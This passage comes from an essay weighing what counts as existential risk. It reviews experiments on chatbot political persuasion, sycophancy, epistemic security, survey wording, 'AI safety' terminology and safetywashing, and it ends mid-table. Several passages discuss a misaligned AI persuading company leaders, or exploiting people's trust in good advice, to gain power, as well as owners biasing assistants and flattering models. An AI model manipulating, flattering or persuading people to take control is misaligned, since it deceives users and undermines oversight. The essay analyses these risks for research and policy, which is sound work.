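Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". She thought the whole threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that of misaligned AI.

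Both writers argue for the early steps. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice chats at $20 an hour, which is plenty of training data. She also took seriously the evidence that people are hard to persuade. Evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate, political canvassing seemed to have little effect, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

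The later steps are conjecture. Kokotajlo mentions suggestions that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped totalitarian movements, but he doesn't test them, and both inventions also helped people spread science and organise against tyrants. Barnes describes how more faithful copying of ideologies could lead to "stable authoritarianism", or to isolated groups that cannot cooperate. Each step is plausible, but she doesn't estimate how likely it is.

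### What a short conversation can do

Barnes knew of no scalable way to change people's political views in a very short interaction. Researchers have since found one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, one version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5. Talking to a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

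The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, which was 27% more effective than simply telling them to be persuasive. Barnes had guessed that much of the persuasion would come from rhetorical flourish and feigned group loyalty. Giving the models personal information added less than half a point, although Kokotajlo had imagined software that learned which arguments worked on each type of person.

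Training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without permission from a large AI company.

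The most persuasive settings also tended to produce more errors. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the share for GPT-4o's March 2025 version fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. They estimated that a system tuned for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people, since one model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

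In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points. These effects were larger than video advertisements typically produce, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. David Rand, a senior author of this paper and of the British one, told Scientific American that the findings go against the prevailing view that political opinions are extremely hard to change.

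Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots directly with political advertising. In August 2025 they tested four models on 12,988 people. On average, the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots had more room for argument, since the video lasted a minute at most and the median chatbot wrote 614 words. The results are still a useful guide for a campaign that can get people either to watch a video or to talk to a chatbot.

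### Machines against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could be as persuasive as newer models. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions on British policy questions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

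| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, after careers of about 10,000 conversations | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research and 7 of live practice | 9.7 |
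| AI models | An instruction to supply information | About 13 |

The debaters still lost after coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Normally it produced 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the volume of information it can deliver, and these results show no sign of an irresistible technique.

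In another experiment, AI and canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave up real money. But giving away a few pence is very different from abandoning a political party or obeying a coup leader.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions a second time, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

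### From the laboratory to an electorate

Attention is the main practical obstacle. The median conversation on policy in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were being paid. Suppose a campaign persuaded 5% of voters to sit through one. Averaged over the whole electorate, the immediate shift would be

0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.6 points,

and several months later it would be about 0.1. That could matter in a very close election if the campaign timed its conversations well, but it is a long way from remaking a country's beliefs.

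People in an experiment may also behave differently from voters at home. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real political environment (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this might have made some participants more guarded and others more patient. Participants in all these studies had also agreed to take part, whereas many of the voters a campaign most wants to reach would close the chat window.

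Getting people's attention is less of a problem for an assistant they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A company that slightly changed how its assistant discussed an election would not have to find or pay for an audience, so the owners of popular assistants are a greater concern than campaigns with their own chatbots.

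Rival persuaders might cancel each other out, as competing advertisements often do. The cheap training method in the 2025 experiments makes this more likely, since small groups could use it too. But if both sides rent their chatbots from the same few companies, those companies can decide which positions the chatbots will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give the suppliers power even when every customer has equal access. Rival persuaders also can't cancel each other out in a country where the government bans its opponents' chatbots.

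### Companions, flattery and long-term use

A single conversation with a stranger is a poor model of the companion that Barnes described. She argued that the main limit on persuasion was personal attention. Friends and partners influence people over thousands of hours, and no propagandist could do the same for millions of people until machines could hold a conversation. An effect that would otherwise fade within months might persist if the user talks to the same system every day.

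The 2026 follow-up roughly illustrates why repetition matters. If every conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects simply added up, the total after ten conversations would be 19 points. The actual total would probably be smaller, because people who have already heard the best arguments learn less from hearing them again. Repeated conversations could also make people bored or suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

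Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, also makes AI persuasion harder to judge. Barnes predicted that companies would produce it by accident if they trained models on customers' ratings, because people like hearing that they are right. Something similar happened with an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

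Sycophancy is almost the reverse of political persuasion, since it strengthens whatever the user already believes. A sycophantic assistant could make people more certain of many different ideologies rather than move a population towards one, which fits the worry about isolated groups better than the worry about a single dictator. It might also make a delusion worse. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy beliefs, but warns that researchers do not yet understand the causal links well. Case reports alone cannot show how often the chatbot is to blame.

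How much these harms matter as existential risks depends on whether people come to rely on an assistant so heavily that they stop checking its answers against other sources. Measuring this would mean following users for years and testing how they respond when the assistant is wrong.

### Epistemic security

Mass influence and epistemic damage can occur separately. If two parties' chatbots cancel each other out, public opinion doesn't change, but voters may have absorbed hundreds of false claims. Participants in the 2026 experiments were almost completely unable to notice inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

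*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term epistemic security for a society's ability to reliably protect the processes by which people produce, share and judge information. It identifies four threats to this security: hostile or careless people can interfere more easily than before, abundant information leaves people less attention for each piece, close-knit communities reject whatever challenges them, and new technology makes it harder to judge who is trustworthy. Persuasive AI could worsen all four, although the report covers information technology in general and came out before chatbots were widely used.

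The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post truth age* (2022) warns that societies without epistemic security will lose the ability to respond to the most severe risks. The loss of epistemic security would then contribute to existential risk.

The evidence for this route comes mainly from imagined crises. Seger and colleagues developed their scenarios in workshops, and Seger (2026) repeated the exercise in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* with experts who looked for weak points in the UK's information systems and ways to strengthen them. Scenarios can reveal weaknesses that nobody had considered, but they can't show how much more likely a catastrophe becomes. The historical record is mixed. False claims about COVID-19 vaccines spread worldwide and surely cost lives, yet billions of people were vaccinated within two years.

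AI could also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that gave them specific counterevidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues found that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so whether AI persuasion helps or harms depends on who deploys it and how well they check its claims.

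The comparison also has to include whatever the chatbot replaces. A voter who asks an assistant about immigration policy might otherwise have read a careful newspaper or watched a misleading advertisement. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues, who found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. It is therefore uncertain whether persuasive AI makes a society better or worse informed overall.

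### Persuasion as a way to take power

Arguments about capture often do not require an AI to persuade the public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, argues that the leaders of AI companies would be the obvious first targets for an AI seeking control, and that they might be unusually easy to convince because they already expect AI to turn out well. If so, the average effect on thousands of survey participants is a poor measure of the danger. Getting these leaders' attention would not be an obstacle either, because they work with AI every day.

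*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people would have every incentive to trust a very capable AI because it would give excellent advice most of the time, so it would not have to win them over as a salesman does. They might follow a harmful suggestion for the same reason they followed a hundred good ones. Short debates with strangers cannot test this. A better experiment would have people work with an assistant for months, give them good reasons to rely on it, and then test whether they caught a harmful recommendation.

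Organisations have defences that individuals lack. A board can require several people to approve a major decision, use separate AI systems to check one another, and exclude AI advice from some important decisions. These defences would be weaker if everyone consulted the same model, or if a rival seemed about to gain an advantage by moving faster.

A human owner of an AI could also use persuasion, which 80,000 Hours treats as one way that power might become concentrated. The owner of a popular assistant would be unusually well placed to try this. The assistant could recommend politicians friendly to its owner, omit awkward facts or discourage protest. Because each user would see a different answer, the bias would be harder to spot than a newspaper's, though auditors could still find it by asking the same questions many times.

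The most direct route to lock-in combines persuasion with censorship. One reader of Barnes's post sketched a world in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, without any major new technology. Such a regime would not need superhuman persuasion, because it could silence anyone who argued back. To count as an existential catastrophe, it would also have to control most of humanity's future and last almost indefinitely. Persuasion could help it do both, but so far the case for permanence is clearest for the mechanisms MacAskill and Assadi described, in which machines enforce the rules whether or not people believe in them.

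Kokotajlo also worried about people who use the tools on themselves. A movement might ask its members to talk regularly with a chatbot that strengthened their faith, and they might all agree. If the practice worked and the movement won, its values could become fixed without a dictator or a deceived population. Another reader pointed out that such a change might be irreversible because people who had adopted the new values would have no interest in reversing it. This is a possible direct route, but it requires one movement to beat every rival and then stop changing, which no religion or ideology has done.

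### How far the evidence is from permanence

The longest of these follow-ups ended within ten months. If the effect had faded at a constant rate, a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months would mean that it halved every two to four months, with at least two-thirds left after the first month. But in the 2025 experiments, only 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and participants, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly, while a small part fades slowly and might last for years.

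Even a lifelong change of opinion would fall far short of lock-in. To show permanence, researchers would need evidence that persuasion had disabled the usual ways in which societies change course, such as children disagreeing with their parents. They could look for users who remained changed for years after they stopped using a system, or who refused to consult any other source. They could also check whether children who learned from AI tutors held their parents' or government's views much more uniformly than earlier generations did. In politics, a warning sign would be a government that kept public support despite repeated failures, such as failed harvests or lost wars.

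None of the experiments described here shows any of this. They changed people's opinions on policies and candidates, but the participants were free to talk to others afterwards, and most of the change was gone within a year.

### Separate verdicts

Mass influence by AI is a serious harm, but not an existential risk. Its immediate effects are larger than those of most political advertising, but they are mostly temporary, limited by people's attention and open to challenge from opponents. Regulators have good reason to require disclosure or audits during elections even if the risk isn't existential. This judgment would change if field studies found large shifts in opinion across whole populations that lasted for years despite free competition between persuaders.

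Epistemic damage is a possible existential risk factor, provisionally below the minimum of 0.1 percentage points. Under the assumptions used for feeds, AI persuasion would have to increase the politically sensitive half of existential risk by about 1.2% to reach that minimum. This could easily happen if AI persuasion left people unable to agree on basic facts during a crisis. AI persuasion could also reduce that half of the risk by correcting errors and explaining the evidence. A central estimate near zero is reasonable, with a wide range on both sides, and research to narrow that range would be worth funding.

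Persuasion used for capture is provisionally a significant existential risk factor. Barnes guessed that a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion across society. If Ord's 10% risk from AI consists of such scenarios, persuasion plays a part in 2.5 percentage points of it. Persuasion's own contribution is smaller, because an AI that could not persuade people might hack or bribe its way to power. To reach the minimum, persuasion would have to be essential in

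0.001 ÷ (0.10 × 0.25) = 0.04,

or one in 25 of those cases. That seems more likely than not, since most ways for an AI to gain power need some human cooperation. The inputs are guesses, however, and someone who thinks that misaligned AI is very unlikely, or that it would have plenty of other methods, could put the contribution below the minimum.

The direct route, in which persuasion alone fixes humanity's values forever, remains speculative. A takeover by an AI system or its owner would be a direct existential risk, but an assessor should classify it as loss of control or concentration of power, with persuasion as one of the means. A funder who cares about capture should therefore put less weight on how much a chatbot changes the average voter's views, and more on whether people with authority can tell when an assistant they trust is misleading them.

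## What it costs to draw the category too wide or too narrow

Some of the verdicts on feeds, weapons and persuasion are close calls, and a few are probably wrong. Drawing the category too wide or too narrow has bad consequences, but the evidence is stronger for some of these consequences than for others.

| Error | Cost | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too wide | A weak claim gets the priority due to extinction | Simple arithmetic shows how; nobody has measured how often it happens |
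| Too wide | Estimates of risk stop being comparable | Good, from several surveys |
| Too wide | Names such as "AI safety" lose their meaning | Good evidence of the confusion, much less of any damage |
| Too wide | False alarms make experts less credible | Very little for AI |
| Too narrow | Funders neglect risk factors and slow routes | Strong arguments, few measurements |
| Too narrow | People treat present harms as minor | Experiments find no consistent effect on the public; effects on institutions are unknown |

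### How a label can decide a grant

Suppose a funder has $1 million and two proposals that would each use all of it. One team wants to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. The funder puts existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1% this century and expects the project to remove one part in 5,000 of it:

0.01 × 1/5,000 = 0.000002,

or two in a million. The other team wants to audit video recommendations and would remove one part in 1,000 of the harm that feeds do. The funder has already listed feeds as an existential risk. It has no estimate for them, so it assumes they are about as dangerous as pandemics and uses 1% again. The audit then appears to cut existential risk by ten in a million, and it wins easily.

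If the funder had traced the route through political division, it might have put the contribution of feeds at 0.03 percentage points. The audit would then be worth

0.0003 × 1/1,000 = 0.0000003,

or 0.3 in a million, less than a sixth as much as the screening project. The whole mistake lies in the 1%, which the funder took from the label.

A narrow category can cause the opposite mistake. Imagine a third team that could remove a thousandth of a risk factor that adds 0.8 percentage points to existential risk, perhaps by easing tension between two nuclear powers. Its project would reduce existential risk by eight in a million, four times as much as the screening would. A funder that supports only work on direct existential risks would reject the project without calculating its benefit.

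All these figures are invented, and there is no good record of how often real funders draw the category too wide or too narrow. In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving avoided drawing it too wide by asking applicants to show how their work was relevant to a global catastrophe.

### What surveys end up measuring

A broad category also makes estimates hard to compare, because each survey designer has to choose which part of it to ask about. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the worst outcomes in four ways. For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist, and estimate how likely the long-run result was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other three questions were about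 extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw only one of those three.

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted definitions clear enough that events could show whether they had been met. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger, defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

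| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | "Extremely bad" result of high-level machine intelligence | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers | The same, because people cannot control AI | None | 10% |
| AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
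| Tournament AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Tournament AI experts | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
| "Skeptical" group | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| "Concerned" group | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% |

The researchers' answers to two of the questions contradict each other. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Yet the median estimate was twice as high for loss of control, and the mean was 19.4% against 16.2%. Different people answered the two questions, but with 661 and 1,321 respondents, chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair given how widely individuals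 differed, but a funder may still care whether a risk is 5% or 10%.

Estimates of risk depend heavily on which outcome is counted. In the tournament, the same forecasters gave probabilities four to six times higher for the death of a tenth of humanity than for extinction.

The institute had first hoped to stay closer to Ord's definition. Josh Rosenberg of the institute wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team could not find satisfactory criteria for when an unrecoverable dystopia had begun or when humanity's potential was gone. The 0.12% and 20% figures therefore exclude a rich world under a permanent dictator. One forum user, who saw no reason for the economy to collapse after an AI takeover, thought the institute's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes to expect from one. If so, using Ord's definition would make the estimate about four times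 as large.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics in the institute's research see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. Some of the disagreement is therefore also about timing, which can't be seen in answers to a question that stops at 2100.

A narrower category would remove only some of these problems. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted one of Grace and colleagues' questions for an audience at Harvard, whose median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared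 with 5% among AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, people picked from ranges, and the surveys were more than two years apart, so nobody can say which difference mattered most.

A survey designer can reduce the confusion by asking separately about extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, and giving a date for each. Giving half the respondents percentages and the other half odds also helps, because the gap between the two groups' answers shows how far to trust either.

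### How "AI safety" came to cover so much

The term "AI safety", like "existential", has broadened in meaning. In *Alignment and safety part one*, David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, recalls that people worried about extinction took up the term around 2015. He thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This partly worked, but they then needed a new phrase, "AI existential safety", for what they had originally meant.

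Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone, dislikes the broad use of "AI safety". In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), he says that preventing extinction and making banks' AI lend fairly need different names, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre agreed that people should say exactly which danger they mean.

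Yudkowsky's own solution was the deliberately clumsy "AI notkilleveryoneism". The research institute he co-founded, MIRI (2023), used it in a post about alignment, but it never caught on widely. The term is hard to misread, but it leaves out permanent dictatorship and any AI takeover that spares some people. The other obvious candidate was "alignment", but Nate Soares of MIRI complained in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* that this word was losing its meaning too.

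Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputes that the broad meaning came second. She told Albergotti that research on safe algorithms had always covered a wide range of harms, and that the British government had tried to narrow it. Both histories may be right about different groups of researchers, in which case neither group has a special claim to the name.

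The British institute began with a broad remit that later appeared to narrow. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, insisted that its work wouldn't change, and told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

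Critics can blame this on a category drawn too wide, since a government could drop part of a loosely defined remit while saying that nothing had changed, or on one drawn too narrow, since research on bias lost a public sponsor. Extinction was not the stated reason for the change, and the institute's new priorities included fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which already harm people, as well as chemical and biological weapons.

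A vague name may also let companies present ordinary progress as safety work. To test this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability, then checked whether models that ranked high on it also ranked high on safety tests. A correlation near 100% means that a safety test mostly measures general ability. They treated anything below 40% as low.

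| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising AI that is smarter than people | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |

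This supports the worry about vagueness but not the usual remedy of removing social harms. Tests of bias were generally among the hardest to use for passing off gains in general ability as safety progress, though Ren and colleagues found exceptions. QuALITY, a test used by researchers who worry about superhuman AI, tracked general ability most closely of the six. A company could therefore exaggerate its safety progress more easily with QuALITY than with a test about stereotypes. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may have changed.

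It is less clear that the confusion has done much harm. Krueger thinks opponents of regulation have used the association with bias and "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about extinction, but he concludes that this has not damaged the debate too badly. In what amounted to a small test of this, Grace and colleagues gave some AI researchers a definition of "AI safety research" that included work on bias and gave others the same definition without it. The two groups gave similar answers about how much society should prioritize safety research. AI researchers may be harder to put off than politicians, but the result is evidence against the idea that mentioning bias drives supporters away.

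### False alarms and drastic remedies

If experts call many things existential and none of them ends the world, people may stop listening. This is plausible, but there is little evidence of it in AI. Critics of Yudkowsky still bring up his early prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, though nobody has shown that it lost him support. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, about 55% of the researchers who answered one question thought that people's concerns about AI risk were due to misunderstandings of the research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This result suggests a credibility problem, but it doesn't show that broad definitions caused it.

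The closest evidence comes from weather warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. Later research has been mixed. The comparison is also loose, because people hear many tornado warnings and can check each one within hours, whereas a warning about this century cannot be shown to be false until the century is over.

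A warning that a technology has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe can be right even if the catastrophe never happens, as it usually won't. Experts can protect themselves from seeming wrong by giving the probability along with the warning, which is harder when they use "existential" to mean only "very bad".

A mistaken alarm can also do harm if people act on it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) calls this "response risk", the chance that the remedy makes things worse. Its example is Bostrom's suggestion that a world full of easily made weapons might need surveillance and policing of everyone. An authoritarian government could take over such a system and use it to stay in power. The more readily officials accept that a danger is existential, the easier such measures are to justify.

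### Dangers that a narrow category misses

Cremer and Kemp object more broadly to how the field picks its subjects. They argue that people who ask "Is this an existential risk?" usually look for a single hazard that could kill everyone. They say that a field run this way "will end up writing science fiction", because it favours speculative dangers, where a writer can imagine the missing steps, over dangers such as climate change, where data limit what a writer can claim.

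They would ask how much a process raises the probability of human extinction, given the state of the world and how vulnerable societies are. They doubt that anyone knows enough to separate existential risks neatly from global catastrophes, because disasters interact and set off others. As they point out, economists struggle to forecast growth even a year ahead.

This is close to measuring a factor's contribution, and it is a good reason not to dismiss a harm just because it needs a second disaster. But the argument from ignorance has limits, because if nobody knows which catastrophes would change humanity's long-term course, it is also impossible to tell how much a feed algorithm adds to them. Demanding data also favours familiar dangers over new ones. The first country to build a fully automated army, for example, will have no earlier cases to learn from.

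Cremer and Kemp want a narrower category in one respect. They object that "potential" and "expected value" bring in the values of a small group. They also note that Bostrom's early definition would count a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology as an existential catastrophe. They would therefore study the causes of global catastrophe and of extinction as scientific questions, and treat it as a separate ethical matter whether extinction is bad and which forms of society are good or bad. A permanent dictatorship would fall under the ethical study of societies. People would still have to estimate how likely one was, so a funder would still have to combine facts and values.

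Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, make a fuller case for slow and indirect routes. They borrow a formula from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the external danger, such as an engineered virus. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb, such as distrust of doctors. Exposure is how much the two meet, which might depend on how many people travel by air. The formula is only a rough guide, since nobody can put exact numbers on all three parts. But under it, halving a society's vulnerability could reduce risk as much as halving the hazard, and feeds and propaganda can count as contributors to risk even though neither is a hazard on the scale of a virus.

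Some vulnerabilities come from human nature or from where people live, others from failure to act or from action that goes wrong, and a few are deliberate. Liu and colleagues use these differences to identify a wider range of remedies. If a vulnerability exists because nobody has built the necessary institution, a new law may help more than a new technology.

They warn that a list of hazards can give governments a false sense of security. Officials might pay for technical research on AI safety, conclude that they have dealt with AI, and avoid slower or more expensive reforms. The same AI can also affect several risks at once. Better surveillance might catch someone making a deadly virus, but it could also help a dictator find opponents. It could even reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, which might tempt a rival to strike first. An assessor who considered only whether an AI could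 take over the world would miss all three effects.

Lesser harms could matter in a similar way. Liu and colleagues suggest that unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda might make the public so anxious about technology that governments pass hasty laws or stop cooperating with one another. Kasirzadeh includes social harms because they may weaken a society before the final shock. Neither estimates how likely these routes are, so their work is better evidence that a narrow search may miss something than of how much it misses.

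### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics believe that talk of existential risk takes attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers, though the committee accepted that catastrophic risks were possible.

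*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) sets out the complaints on both sides. People who work on bias and discrimination say that existential risk has drawn away money, students and government attention, and that it suits technology companies to discuss hypothetical machines instead of the harm their products do now. People who work on extinction risk dispute the imbalance in funding and reply that dealing only with present harms may be futile if a catastrophe is coming.

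Word choice can make this worse. Bristow and colleagues point out that calling discrimination a "near-term" problem suggests that people who care about it are short-sighted, even though discrimination may last for generations. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction also suggests that someone arrested because of a faulty algorithm has no safety problem.

The charge of distraction includes one claim about people's concern and another about what institutions do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines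 in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants thought more likely than existential ones throughout.

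One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so that experiment makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

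These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses, but they cannot show the effect of years of such coverage. The main results also come from separate ratings, which let people rate every danger highly without choosing between them. A funder with a fixed budget does have to choose, and so does a legislative committee with ten days for hearings, since any day it spends on extinction leaves less time for discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave questions about funding, expertise and regulation open.

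Researchers could test the claim about institutions by counting grants, hearings and new rules before and after a burst of publicity about extinction, and by comparing countries where the publicity was stronger or weaker. The British institute's change of name is a poor test because the institute dropped some present harms while giving more attention to others. For now, fear of distracting the public is not a strong reason for a funder to stay silent about existential risk, but the funder should still check what its own grants displace.

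### Three ways to repair the category

One remedy is to keep "existential risk" strict and publish a separate list of risk factors. *What could go wrong?* describes a list of roughly this kind, a 2023 report from the United Nations' disaster-reduction office on hazards that could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe when they meet matching vulnerabilities. A strict category makes surveys and estimates easier to compare, but donors and ambitious researchers may treat the risk factors as second-rate. A funder can counter this by measuring both lists in percentage points of existential risk and paying for them from the same budget.

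Another option is a broad category with subtypes, roughly as Liu and colleagues propose. It includes slow routes to catastrophe and encourages lawyers and disaster researchers to help. But people tend to drop the subtypes when they repeat a claim. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a one-in-six chance of extinction, although his figure also includes collapse and dystopia. People similarly blurred the distinctions within "AI safety" once the term covered both crashes and extinction.

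The most radical remedy is to give up the category and rank everything by expected value. Arepo (2022) argues in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that "existential catastrophe" is misleading because it can describe a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies but never settles other planets. Arepo would keep sharp categories for differences in kind, such as between plants and animals, but not for differences in degree, such as between hills and mountains. On this view, even a setback like the 2008 financial crisis slightly raises the risk of early extinction, so it belongs on the same scale as a nuclear war. MacAskill and Assadi's case against maxipok lends support to this approach because it gives weight to lasting losses that fall below any threshold.

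Ranking is the best of the three in principle, but it needs numbers that hardly anyone has. If people's estimates can shift almost a millionfold depending on how the question is asked, a single ranked list may look far more exact than it is. Ranking also cannot replace a definition in a law or a survey question.

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
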